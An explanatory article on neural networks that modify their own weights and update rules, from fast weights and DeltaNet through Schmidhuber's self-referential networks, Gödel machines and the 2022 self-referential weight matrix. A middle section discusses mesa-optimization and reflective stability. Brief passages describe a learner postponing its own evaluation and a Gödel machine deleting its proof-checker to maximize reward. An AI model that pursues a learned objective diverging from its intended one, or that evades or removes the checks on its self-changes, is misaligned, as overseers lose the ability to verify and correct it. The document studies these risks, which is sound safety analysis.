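# Neural networks that rewrite their own update rules, from self-referential weight matrices to nested learning

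## How a network can change its own weights while it runs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In most networks, the weights stop changing when training ends. A self-modifying network keeps changing them as it processes its input, and it also changes its update rule, the formula that determines how the weights change in response to an input or an error. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks of this kind in the early 1990s. Google researchers returned to the idea in 2025 with HOPE, a design for language models, and by September 2026 another group had applied it to images. All of these designs build on older techniques, namely gradient descent, fast weights and an error-correcting formula from 1960.

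### Weights, objectives and the end of training

In its simplest form, one layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers x by a grid of weights W and passes on the result, Wx. The weights alone determine what the layer does, which is why Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) call the weight matrix the network's program in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*. Engineers choose an objective rather than writing this program by hand. The objective is the quantity that the update rule should reduce or increase. For a language model, it is usually the error in predicting the next word. Gradient descent then finds the weights.

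The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how steeply the objective rises as that weight goes up. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

W_new = W − (step size) × (gradient)

Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, an input of 1 and a desired output of 5. Its output is 2, which is 3 too low. If the objective is half the squared error, the gradient is −3, and a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 2.3. On the next pass, the output is only 2.7 too low. Training a large model repeats this update many times for billions of weights. A procedure called backpropagation computes all the gradients by carrying the error backwards through the layers.

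Once training stops, the weights no longer change. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. A deployed language model has what training stored in its weights and the text in its current input. It can pick up a new task from a few examples in that text (in-context learning), but in a standard model this doesn't change the weights. The information is held in activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes from its current input, and is lost when the text is removed.

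### Fast weights

Fast weights are weights that change while the model reads its input. The idea is almost as old as neural networks. Irie and Gershman (2025) note in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts discussed "alterable synapses" in 1943. In the 1980s Christoph von der Malsburg, and later Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut, described networks whose effective weights combined a slow part with a fast part. Hinton and Plaut trained both parts with the same algorithm at different speeds. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) write in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that before 1991 no network had learned by gradient descent to compute the changes to its own fast weights or another network's.

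Schmidhuber's arrangement has two networks. The slow network gets its weights from training and normally keeps them. The fast network starts out empty and serves as a memory. For each input x (a word, say, or a patch of an image) the slow network computes three lists of numbers by multiplying x with three matrices of its own:

k = W_K x,  v = W_V x,  q = W_Q x

The key k is the address written to, the value v is the content to be stored there, and the query q is the address read from. The memory is the fast weight matrix W. Writing adds one term to it, and reading is a single multiplication:

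write: W_new = W + vkᵀ  read: y = Wq

The term vkᵀ is an outer product, a matrix in which each entry is one element of v times one element of k. A memory with a thousand rows and a thousand columns has a million entries, far too many for a slow network to produce one by one at every word. With the outer product, the network can change the whole memory by producing only v and k, two lists of a thousand numbers each.

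This design from the early 1990s is closely related to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer keeps all its past keys and values in a store that grows with the text. It compares each new query with every stored key, and a function called softmax sharpens the comparison so that the best matches dominate. Schlag and his co-authors showed that without the softmax, the growing store reduces algebraically to a single matrix of fixed size, which is updated by adding vkᵀ. Computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square, but retrieval is less precise. Irie and Gershman report that transformers still beat fast-weight models by a wide margin on tasks that require exact retrieval, and for now engineers often combine the two.

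### The delta rule

The additive write doesn't depend on what the memory already holds, so storing the same pair twice in an empty memory makes a read return twice the value. The memory's capacity is also limited. Two keys avoid interfering with each other only if they are orthogonal, and a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Schlag and colleagues point out that beyond d keys, reads start to return mixtures of the stored values.

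The delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960, writes only the difference between the wanted value and the value that the memory now returns for the key:

W_new = W + b(v − Wk)kᵀ

Here b is the step size. Suppose the memory W has two rows, (5, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and the new key is k = (0, 1, 0). Multiplying W by this key picks out the second column, so the memory returns (2, 0). The target value is (4, 6), so the difference is (2, 6). With b = 0.5, the update adds half of this difference, (1, 3), to the second column. The rows become (5, 3, 0) and (1, 3, 0).

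The query (0, 1, 0) then returns (3, 3), halfway between the old content and the new. With b = 1 it would have returned (4, 6), and writing the same pair again would have changed nothing. The additive rule would have given (6, 6) after the first write and (10, 12) after the second. The key (1, 0, 0) still returns (5, 1) because it is at right angles to the key just written. A query between the two keys, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0), returns a blend, (5.4, 3).

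The delta rule is a step of gradient descent on half the squared length of v − Wk. The gradient of this objective with respect to W is −(v − Wk)kᵀ, and a step of size b against it gives the formula above. The one-weight example from earlier was the delta rule with k = 1, v = 5 and b = 0.1. So during ordinary use, the network updates W once per input with a formula that engineers normally use for training.

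In DeltaNet, the version that Schlag and colleagues built, the slow network also computes b for each input, as a number between 0 and 1 that they call the write strength. Irie and Gershman report that DeltaNet has consistently outperformed the purely additive memory in language modelling, game playing, time-series classification and image generation. If b can go as high as 2, DeltaNet can also track whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones, which memories that only add and fade cannot do. The other common refinement is fading, in which the update multiplies the old memory by a retention factor, the share to be kept, before writing. Some models hold that factor constant and others compute it from the input.

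### An inner loop inside outer training

A memory that runs gradient descent on its own objective is a small learner, and a separate process has to train it to learn well. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. The inner loop is the sequence of fast-weight updates while the model reads. Outer training is the slow optimization, normally before release, that sets the model's starting weights, including those of the slow network. Behrouz and his co-authors describe even the plain additive memory as one optimization nested in another, and they sort the parts of a model into levels by how often each part changes. The fast weights are at a faster level than the slow weights.

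The two loops have different objectives. The inner loop takes k and v as given and reduces the gap between v and Wk for the current input. Outer training reduces the error in the final output, such as a predicted next word, over many sequences. Engineers don't specify which keys and values the slow network should produce, and outer training shapes them only through their effect on that final error.

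A 2023 construction by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, which Irie and Gershman work through, shows that the inner loop can amount to learning in the full sense. The task is regression. The model sees pairs of an input z and the correct answer f(z), then has to give the answer for a new z. Von Oswald and colleagues chose the slow weights by hand so that the key is z and the value is the error a linear model would make on z. The additive write then sums error times input over all the pairs, which is the same sum that a step of gradient descent on those examples would compute. Reading the memory with the new z and flipping a sign gives the prediction of a linear model trained for one step, without any change to the slow weights.

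For this to work, the model's input must include the right answers, either alongside each example or one step late. In next-word prediction this happens automatically, because the correct answer to each prediction is the next input word. Irie and Gershman are therefore not surprised that large language models learn in context.

Outer training can also set the weights the memory starts from on each new input. DeltaNet starts from zeros, but later designs learn these initial weights, so the memory starts with something useful and needs fewer examples to adapt.

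### Three degrees of self-modification

Many systems change some of their weights during use, and far fewer change how they learn. It helps to separate three designs.

In the simplest case, the memory changes under a completely fixed rule. In dynamic evaluation, a long-standing technique in language modelling, the model keeps training by ordinary gradient descent on the text it is reading. The text provides the input and the target, and a person has chosen the algorithm in advance. The rule was also fixed in the associative memories of the 1970s, whose designers built it in and supplied the patterns to be linked.

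In a delta-rule network such as DeltaNet, the quantities inside the update rule also change. Each input x produces a new key k, value v and step size b, so the memory may store one word almost completely and the next hardly at all. But the matrices that compute those quantities from the input stay fixed. If the layer receives the same x at the start and end of a long document, it will compute the same k, v and b both times, however much the memory has changed in between.

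The remaining design removes that restriction by turning the weights that produce the keys, values and step sizes into fast weights, which the rule rewrites along with everything else. The same x can then yield a different key and step size on page ten than on page one. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, describe this as a model modifying "not only what it remembers but also how it learns". The modern self-referential weight matrix of 2022 keeps everything in one matrix, while HOPE's self-modifying memory uses a separate memory for each quantity.

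To update the producing weights, the network needs a target value for them to learn. Behrouz and colleagues first consider a version in which all the memories share one value as their target. They consider this version fully adaptive but not yet self-modifying, because the model relies only on the incoming data to determine how it should change. In their final version, each memory passes the shared value through its own current weights and learns the result, which is called a self-generated target.

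The phrase "rewriting its own update rule" overstates what these networks can change. The algebraic form of the delta rule is fixed in the program code, and the networks can rewrite only the values that go into it. Those values still have a large effect, since a network with a step size near zero learns almost nothing, and one with different keys learns something else. Irie and Gershman note that merging the slow and fast networks into one can widen the range of computations a model can perform but makes training inefficient. Each step needs the weights left by the previous step, which makes it hard to process a long text in parallel.

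### Mesa-optimization

A trained model that runs its own optimization is an old worry in AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named this mesa-optimization in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The trained model's objective, called the mesa-objective, may differ from the training objective, because training selects for good results on the training data and more than one objective can produce those results.

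Their illustration is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same score throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the two objectives lead to different behavior, and an agent that learned the second will competently seek red objects instead of doors.

Irie and Gershman apply the term to fast weights, since outer training optimizes the slow network and the fast network then reduces an objective of its own. The term fits only loosely, because Hubinger and his co-authors were mainly concerned with optimization that nobody had planned, whereas in a delta-rule network an engineer deliberately put in the inner optimizer and wrote its squared-error formula. *MesaNet* (2025), which describes a related layer that solves its inner problem to the optimum instead of taking one step, makes the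 useful distinction that outer training discovers the objectives of the inner optimization but not the optimizers. That is, training discovers which values to store at which keys. Such an objective concerns the contents of a memory, and showing that a network has one does not show that it has a goal about doors or the world.

### Two kinds of stability

Engineers and safety researchers both ask whether a self-modifying system is stable, and they mean different things by it.

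An update rule is numerically stable if the weights stay bounded as updates accumulate. Under the delta rule, each write multiplies the error for its key by 1 − b|k|², where b is the step size and |k| is the length of the key. With a key of length one, any step size between 0 and 2 shrinks the error. If b|k|² reaches 3, the error doubles in size and changes sign with each repeated write. Designers therefore usually rescale keys to a fixed length. The risk is greater when the network also rewrites the weights that produce b and k, because one oversized update can then cause another. Peng and colleagues found that this feedback can destabilize training.

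A system that can change itself is reflectively stable if it keeps its objective through those changes. The term comes from work on idealized agents. Yudkowsky writes in *Reflective stability* that an agent is reflectively stable in some regard if, given the choice of how to build a successor or alter its own code, it will only build one that thinks similarly in that regard. An agent that values only paperclips is stable in this sense because it would build only other agents that value paperclips, so a stable objective need not be a good one. An agent content with any good-enough outcome may not be stable, since it could approve of a successor that pushes for the maximum. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) applies the definition to alignment, which is reflectively stable if an AI that can choose to modify itself stays aligned to the same goals.

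Neither property implies the other. A network's weights can stay small while the behaviour they encode changes a great deal, so a proof that the weights stay bounded doesn't show that the network's goals are preserved. Yudkowsky's definition also concerns an agent that considers a change and chooses it, whereas a delta-rule network applies a formula that changes its weights at every input, without considering the change. For networks like these, the practical question is whether an objective is preserved over many automatic updates.

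### Four questions

Four questions bring out the differences between one self-modifying network and another. DeltaNet, where the answers are still simple, gives a baseline.

1. What does the network rewrite? In DeltaNet, only the fast memory.
2. What stays fixed? The slow weights, and the form of the delta rule.
3. Who sets the target? The slow network, which computes each value from the current input with weights that outer training has settled.
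4. What can an outsider inspect? The squared-error formula, the frozen slow weights, and a log of every key, value and step size. The formula is easy to read and the same for every input, but it only requires the memory to return v when given k. The reasons for choosing that v are in the slow weights, which an outsider can at least examine once and expect to find unchanged the next day.

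## The first self-referential networks and their tests for self-changes, 1993 to 2003

In DeltaNet and the fast-weight networks of the early 1990s, only outer training changes the slow weights. Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) described a network that could change all its weights, including those that produced the changes. The design could not reject a harmful change while the network ran. Over the next ten years, Schmidhuber and his colleagues developed two tests for self-changes. One measures whether reward came in faster after a change, and the other requires a mathematical proof before the change is made.

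### Reading and writing weights by address

The 1993 design is a recurrent network, which means that the activations at one time step feed into the next. Every weight has a binary address, like a cell in a computer's memory, and special units work with these addresses:

- The analyzing units (ana) hold the address of a weight to read. An input unit, val, receives that weight's value one step later.
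- The modifying units (mod) hold the address of a weight to change, and an output unit, Δ, holds the amount to add.
- The eval units receive the network's current errors, meaning the desired outputs minus the actual ones.

Two formulas describe reading and writing. Here adr(w) is the address of weight w, and the sum runs over all the weights:

read: val(t+1) = Σ g(|ana(t) − adr(w)|²) · w(t)

write: w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) · g(|mod(t) − adr(w)|²)

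The function g equals 1 when the two addresses match and drops to almost zero when they are a short distance apart. If the modifying units hold the address 101 and Δ is 0.2, the weight at 101 rises by 0.2 and the others hardly change. The network uses g instead of an ordinary memory lookup, which has no gradient. Because g is smooth, outer training can work backwards through every read and write.

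The weights that feed the modifying units and Δ have addresses too, so the network can alter them and thereby change which weights it modifies next and by how much. DeltaNet can vary only the quantities inside the delta rule, whereas the 1993 network's fixed operation is more primitive. It adds an amount to one weight, and the network could build a learning procedure out of many such additions. Each input stays in place for several time steps to allow time for these additions. Schmidhuber argues that the network can in principle compute any computable function from weights and errors to weight changes, within the limits of its size and running time.

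During outer training, the network runs through a training sequence, changing its weights as it goes, and the training algorithm adds up the squared errors over all time steps. Gradient descent on that total then adjusts only the initial weights, and the next sequence starts from the new values. People still supply the desired outputs and the error formula, which the network can't alter.

This procedure takes a lot of memory and computation. The training algorithm has to track how every current weight depends on every initial weight, which takes n² numbers for n weights, and the computation per time step grows as n² log n. (The paper's abstract gives n log n, but its derivation gives the higher figure.) Even a network with one ordinary input and one ordinary output needs nine analyzing and nine modifying units to address all its own weights. With the other special units, the network has 23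 units and 460 weights, so the algorithm must update more than 200,000 dependencies at every step.

Schmidhuber also expected the error to have many local minima, settings that any small change makes worse although better settings exist elsewhere. He called the design a thought experiment. In a companion paper on the same network, *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm* (1993), he left experiments for future work. When Irie and colleagues revived the idea in 2022, with keys in place of addresses, they knew of few if any practical studies of such networks.

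Outer training discourages harmful self-changes only on the training sequences. On a new sequence, the eval units may show growing errors, but the network may already have altered the weights that determine whether it reverses its last change.

### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a check on self-changes that sits outside the part of the learner that changes. The learner uses reinforcement learning, so it receives occasional rewards instead of correct answers. The part that changes is its policy, which determines what it does next. In the experiments, the policy was a table of probabilities for choosing program instructions rather than a neural network, but the check works for anything a computer can copy and restore.

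Before each change to the policy, the algorithm saves the old values on a stack. From time to time it runs a check, which ends by placing a tag on the stack with the current time and the total reward so far. At the next check, the algorithm compares the average reward per step since the latest tag with the average since the tag before, or since the learner started if there is no earlier tag. If the more recent average isn't higher, the algorithm restores the old values saved above the latest tag, removes that tag and repeats the comparison one tag further down.

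Suppose a learner has collected a total reward of 24 by time 60, 38 by time 80 and 50 by time 100. It changed its policy at times 60 and 80, and a check takes place at time 100.

| Measured from | Reward up to time 100 | Steps | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| First change, time 60 | 26 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Second change, time 80 | 12 | 20 | 0.60 |

The average since the second change, 0.60, is below the average since the first, 0.65, so the algorithm undoes the second change. It then keeps the first change because 0.65 is above the lifetime average of 0.50. The second change is undone even though 0.60 is also above the lifetime average, because the learner had been earning 0.70 per step between times 60 and 80.

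The first change can still fail a later check. If only 5 more units of reward arrived by time 150, the average since time 60 would drop to 31/90, or about 0.34. That is below the lifetime average of 55/150, or about 0.37, so a check at that point would undo the first change as well.

After every check, then, the averages rise from each surviving tag to the next. Schmidhuber and colleagues guarantee this without any assumptions about the environment, but the guarantee covers only the past record and doesn't show that a change caused the improvement that followed it. In the example, reward may have become easier to find at time 60. The learner has only one lifetime, so each change gets a single measurement, and the algorithm keeps surviving changes on the assumption that they will stay useful until the next check. The guarantee can also hold trivially. A learner that never changes anything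 satisfies it, and if reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, the algorithm will undo every change.

The average reward is computed over all elapsed time, so time spent on learning lowers it. A change also gets credit for all the reward collected after later changes that it made possible. This lets the algorithm judge a change to the learning method itself, whose benefits may appear only several changes later. The bookkeeping takes little computation. The main drawback is the time that the learner spends with a bad change before the next check.

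The learner can influence when that check comes. In the self-modifying version, one instruction ends a series of self-changes and sets how many non-zero rewards must arrive before the check. The researchers thought this flexibility was useful because rewards may come late and no single schedule suits every task. They also acknowledged that self-changes could temporarily postpone the learner's evaluation. In the function-learning experiment described below, they fixed the delay at five rewards. The learner had no instruction for rewriting the check, the stack or the reward signal, so an outsider could read the rule and see which changes it had kept.

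### What the success-story experiments found

A maze experiment gives the clearest evidence for undoing changes, because the researchers ran it with and without the success-story algorithm. An agent had to find a growing set of goals, up to seven, in a 23-by-23-square maze. It searched through small programs, trying probable, fast ones first. In the learning versions, each success made the instructions of the successful program more probable. Finding all the goals the first time each set appeared took 39.4 million steps without learning, 980,000 with learning, and 671,000 with learning and the success-story algorithm. Over the whole run, the algorithm cut the learning version's total from 1.82 million steps to 873,000.

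At the end, 63 changes to parts of the policy were still in force, compared with 996 when no changes were undone. For instance, after the agent found the fifth goal, its probabilities favoured the shortest program for that goal too heavily. The agent then went a long time without enough new reward, so the algorithm reversed some of the changes. This made jump instructions, which the sixth goal required, more probable again. The algorithm also made the learner less sensitive to its step size. Without the algorithm, many settings failed altogether. But the learning rule in this experiment was fixed, so the result supports the undo mechanism and provides little evidence about self-modification.

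A second learner could modify its own policy. It composed programs from seven instructions, one of which raised the probability of a chosen instruction or parameter in the policy by 15 percent. The policy therefore determined how often and where the learner changed it. The tasks progressed from computing x + y to computing (x + y − z)⁸. After about 100 million trials, the learner computed the last function almost perfectly, whereas random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. Of roughly 500,000 self-changes, about 200 were still in effect. The learner used the self-modifying instruction much more often soon after the start and less often near the end, when it had little left to learn.

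The comparison with random search somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since the learner also benefited from tasks that gradually became harder. Schmidhuber and his co-authors found it difficult to tell how much the learner had used self-changes to get better at making self-changes. They also describe an experiment in which two such learners had to fetch keys and open doors for each other. Several standard reinforcement learning methods had failed to solve this task, but the two learners' average trial became 60 times shorter over 130,000 trials.

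### The Gödel machine

The success-story algorithm undoes a bad change only after it has run, when it may already have done lasting damage. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, put the test before the change and replaced the measurement with a proof. The name comes from the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. A solver acts in the environment, and a searcher looks for useful rewrites of the machine's software. The machine starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function is the machine's objective, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher produces candidate rewrites along with attempted proofs, and the machine carries out a rewrite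 only once it has proved this statement:

utility of rewriting now > utility of continuing with the present program

A rewrite that passes may replace the solver, the axioms and even the searcher.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem implies that the machine won't accept the first small improvement it finds if further searching would bring more reward. Continuing with the present program includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the reward from any better rewrites that the searcher would find later. Suppose rewrite A would bring 100 units of future reward, while further searching would soon turn up rewrite B and bring 115, after allowing for the time spent searching. The statement is then false for A, and the machine couldn't prove it from correct axioms. For the same reason, a proof has to take into account all the later self-changes that the present one makes possible.

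The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't contradict one another. Consistent axioms can still describe the environment incorrectly, and a valid proof from them may then lead to a harmful rewrite. The axioms may include probabilities, so the designers don't need to know exactly how the environment will behave, but they do have to describe the possibilities correctly.

The machine can also rewrite its utility function, but only if it first proves that the new one is better according to the old one. When asked whether the machine could give itself a bogus function that promised large rewards, Schmidhuber answered that the switch would have to be justified under the present function. This comes close to reflective stability by construction. An outsider could read the initial utility function and check the proof behind each rewrite, which is much quicker than finding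 the proof.

A function that survives in this way may still be a poor one. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. If a faulty sensor set those bits, the total would still rise. He also describes environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating a single pleasurable action forever. There it might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, which would also remove the test.

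### Limits of proof

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, either at all or with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it would never prove any rewrite useful. It would then never replace its initial solver, but the theorem would still hold because it covers only rewrites the machine has proved useful.

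Some proofs should be short, because the machine only has to show which utility is larger, not calculate either one exactly. For example, if a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the searcher and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to install, it is worth making whatever the exact utilities are.

Finding the proofs is the harder part. The initial searcher tries out programs that generate proofs and gives each one time in proportion to its probability. If the program that would succeed has 20 instructions, each from a set of 10 equally likely ones, its probability is 10⁻²⁰, and the search can take around 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber calls the searcher optimal in its order of complexity, because this factor stays the same however difficult the theorem is. He responds to the size of the factor by pointing out that the machine can rewrite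 its searcher to reduce it, but the machine has to find the proof for that rewrite with the original searcher.

The 2003 paper, which Schmidhuber revised until 2006, reports no experiments. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber took up the question of how to build a Gödel machine in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011). In 2013, Steunebrink told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, that the construction was still "ongoing work" (*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, 2013). By then he had finished Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change its own variables and source code, with about 50 million opportunities per second to interrupt itself and do so.

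The proofs were still missing, and Steunebrink was working on a formal description of the system's behavior that the system itself could reason about. Automated proving usually relies on the data staying fixed during a proof, but here the data included the prover's own state, which changes as it runs. He also mentioned Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. He thought people might have to spend a lot of time testing and correcting a Gödel machine, much as schools do with children, rather than simply starting it and waiting.

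### Measurement in place of proof

Recent systems named after the Gödel machine again judge self-changes by measuring their results. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls the proof requirement impractical and asks for experimental evidence instead. Its system is a coding agent that edits its own code and scores the new versions on programming tasks. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the agent's success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that the agent's language models stay frozen, so the improvement did not come from changes to their weights.

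A benchmark score can also rise by luck, and a system that tests thousands of changes will eventually accept a useless one. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the total chance of this by letting each test use up part of a fixed error budget. With a budget of 5 percent, the first test could have a 2.5 percent chance of accepting a useless change, the second 1.25 percent, and so on, so that the sum never exceeds 5 percent. The guarantee holds only if each test is valid, and it covers only the objective that the tests measure. A stricter budget also makes the system reject more real improvements or do more testing to accept them.

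## The modern self-referential weight matrix of 2022

Schmidhuber's 1993 network could change all its weights, but it addressed them one at a time and took too much computation to train. In 2022, Irie and colleagues replaced the binary addresses with keys and the single-weight changes with the delta rule, so that one update can alter a whole matrix. They called the result a self-referential weight matrix (SRWM) and tested it on images and video games. The SRWM has no counterpart to the success-story algorithm or the Gödel machine's proofs. Nothing checks a self-change when it happens, so its quality depends on the initial state found in outer training.

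### One matrix in place of two

In earlier work, Irie and others had a second fast-weight network rewrite DeltaNet's slow matrix, but the network at the top of such a stack still has fixed weights. The SRWM avoids this by using one matrix W as both the slow matrix and the memory. For each input x, the layer carries out four operations:

compute: (y, k, q, b) = Wx

read the old value: v_old = Wk

read the target: v = Wq

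write: W_new = W + s(v − v_old)kᵀ

The output y goes on to the next layer. The key k is the address to be changed, and the query q is the address from which the layer reads the new content. The layer first applies the softmax function to k and q, which makes the entries of each positive and scales them to add up to one. From here on, k and q stand for these transformed lists. A similar function, the sigmoid, maps b to a step size s between 0 and 1.

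Unlike DeltaNet, the SRWM reads its target from W, the matrix it is about to change. Each read returns an average of the columns of W, weighted by the entries of k or q. The update moves the result for k part of the way towards the result for q.

If the input and output each have d numbers, W has d columns and 3d + 1 rows. The first d rows produce the output, the next 2d produce the key and the query, and the last one produces the step size. Each update applies to all the rows. In practice, Irie and colleagues used 3d + 4 rows to get four step sizes, one each for the rows that produce the output, the key, the query and the step sizes themselves. The layer can then, for example, change its output weights quickly and its key weights slowly.

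As in the 1993 network, gradient descent sets only the layer's initial weights, W₀. The changes the layer then makes to itself are temporary, because each new sequence starts from W₀ again. The layer is part of a larger network whose other layers have ordinary fixed weights, including those that turn an image into a list of numbers, so only part of the system modifies itself.

### One update in numbers

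Take an input of two numbers, x = (1, 0), an output of one number and a single step size. W then has six rows and two columns:

| Row produces | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Output | (4, 2) | (4.2, 2.2) |
| Key, first entry | (0, 1) | (−0.1, 0.9) |
| Key, second entry | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Query, first entry | (2.2, 0.2) | (2.4, 0.4) |
| Query, second entry | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
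| Step size | (0, −4) | (0.4, −3.6) |

Multiplying W by this x picks out the first column, so the output is 4. Softmax turns the raw key (0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5) and the raw query (2.2, 0) into (0.9, 0.1). The raw step size of 0 becomes 0.5.

Reading the output row at the key gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and reading it at the query gives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. Multiplying the difference, 0.8, by the step size of 0.5 gives 0.4. Multiplying that by the key, (0.5, 0.5), gives the update, which adds 0.2 to each of the row's two entries. The other rows change in the same way.

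If the same x arrives again, the output is 4.2. The key has changed to about (0.475, 0.525), and the step size has risen from 0.5 to about 0.6, so the network learns faster from the same input. In DeltaNet, the key and step size would be the same both times.

### The product form

Because the layer reads both values from the same matrix, their difference is Wq − Wk, or W(q − k). Putting this into the write operation gives

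W_new = W + sW(q − k)kᵀ = W[I + s(q − k)kᵀ]

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. Each update therefore multiplies W by a new factor M = I + s(q − k)kᵀ, and after t steps

W_t = W₀M₁M₂…M_t

In the example, M has the rows (1.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the output row (4, 2) by M gives (4.2, 2.2), as before.

A matrix of zeros therefore never changes, since zero times any factor is zero. DeltaNet can start with an empty memory because its values come from the input, but an SRWM needs a non-zero initial state. A single row of zeros also never changes. The two zero rows in the example stay zero whatever the input, so the second entries of the raw key and query are always zero.

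The form also limits what the matrix can hold, because every column of W_t is a linear combination of the columns of W₀. In the example, the new first column is 1.1 times the old first column minus 0.1 times the old second column. The input determines the coefficients, but the layer never writes content from the input directly into the matrix. To store the fact that a certain image has label 3, an SRWM has to recombine columns learned in outer training.

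With a single step size, every row is multiplied by the same product of factors, so two rows that start out identical stay identical, even if one helps to produce the output and the other the key. With four step sizes, each block has its own product. The output block, for instance, is multiplied by factors I + s_y(q − k)kᵀ, where s_y is that block's step size, and k and q are the same for all blocks. Identical rows in different blocks can then become different, but those within the same block stay identical.

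An update changes nothing if q equals k, so the network can stop modifying itself, but the product form doesn't determine whether it will do so at the right time. Each factor depends on the current input and on W itself, so nobody can work out the sequence of factors in advance. A factor can enlarge the matrix as well as shrink it, which matters over long runs, as the later experiments with VisionHOPE show. The form also doesn't determine what purpose the changes serve, and Irie and colleagues acknowledge that, in the long run, there is "no guarantee" that the self-modifications preserve the objective the matrix was trained for.

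### Learning new image classes

The first experiment tested whether the network's changes to its own weights were useful at all. The network read one or five labelled examples of each of five new image classes, one image at a time, and then had to classify an unlabelled image. Random guessing would give 20 percent accuracy. The test classes came from a separate set, and the labels 1 to 5 were assigned at random for each sequence, so the network couldn't rely on labels memorized during outer training.

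| Images and examples per class | DeltaNet (%) | SRWM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot (handwritten characters), 1 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Mini-ImageNet (photographs), 1 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 | 62.7 | 61.4 |
| FC100 (small photographs), 5 | 43.2 | 44.5 |

This is roughly a tie, since a difference of about one point in either direction means little. The published margins of error are at most 0.2 points, but they cover the choice of test images and not the variation between training runs, which is typically high on these tasks. With some random starting points, a network never did better than guessing. HyperTransformer, a method designed specifically for learning from few examples, did better than both on Mini-ImageNet, with 67.1 percent for five examples.

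The SRWM got its Mini-ImageNet results with 3.6 million trainable weights, against 5.5 million for DeltaNet. One reason is that the search for good settings led to wider ordinary layers for DeltaNet. Another is that the SRWM needs fewer weights to produce its keys. Each layer divides its work among 16 heads, which are parallel copies of the computation. An SRWM head computes its key from its own sixteenth of the input, whereas DeltaNet computes keys from the whole input. For a layer 256 numbers wide, this takes 4,096 weights in the SRWM and 65,536 in DeltaNet. Merging the slow and fast matrices thus caused little or no loss of accuracy in this test.

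### A sudden change of dataset

DeltaNet uses the same slow weights for every task, while an SRWM could in principle adapt its way of learning to each task. To test whether this helps, Irie and colleagues joined two datasets into one sequence. The network saw up to 75 images from Omniglot and then, without warning, images from Mini-ImageNet, or the other way round. It had to classify every image as it arrived and received the correct label one step later. Both networks were hard to train in this setting, and many runs got stuck at a poor solution.

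| Order in the sequence | Dataset | DeltaNet (%) | SRWM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot first | Omniglot | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| | Mini-ImageNet | 50.4 | 53.3 |
| Mini-ImageNet first | Mini-ImageNet | 50.7 | 53.5 |
| | Omniglot | 92.2 | 92.9 |

The SRWM led by 2.9 points on the photographs that followed the switch, which the researchers took as evidence of rapid adaptation. But it led by almost as much, 2.8 points, when the photographs came before the switch, so most of the lead must have another source. It may come from training one network on two very different kinds of image, where a flexible update rule should help, or from the delayed labels. Only the Omniglot results suggest that the switch itself helped, since the SRWM's lead there was 0.1 points when the characters came first and 0.7 when they came second.

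After the switch from Omniglot to photographs, both networks were at chance level on the first image of each class. The SRWM led by 46.0 to 43.5 percent on the second image and by 58.0 to 54.8 percent on the tenth.

### Six games at once

ProcGen is a set of video games with automatically generated levels, so researchers can test an agent on levels it has never played. Irie and colleagues trained each agent on six of these games together for 300 million steps, using 200 levels of each game, and then tested it on 600 other levels. The scores below are averages over the six games, on a common scale.

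| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| LSTM (a standard recurrent network) | 28.3 | 15.7 |
| SRWM without self-modification | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| SRWM | 34.6 | 20.0 |

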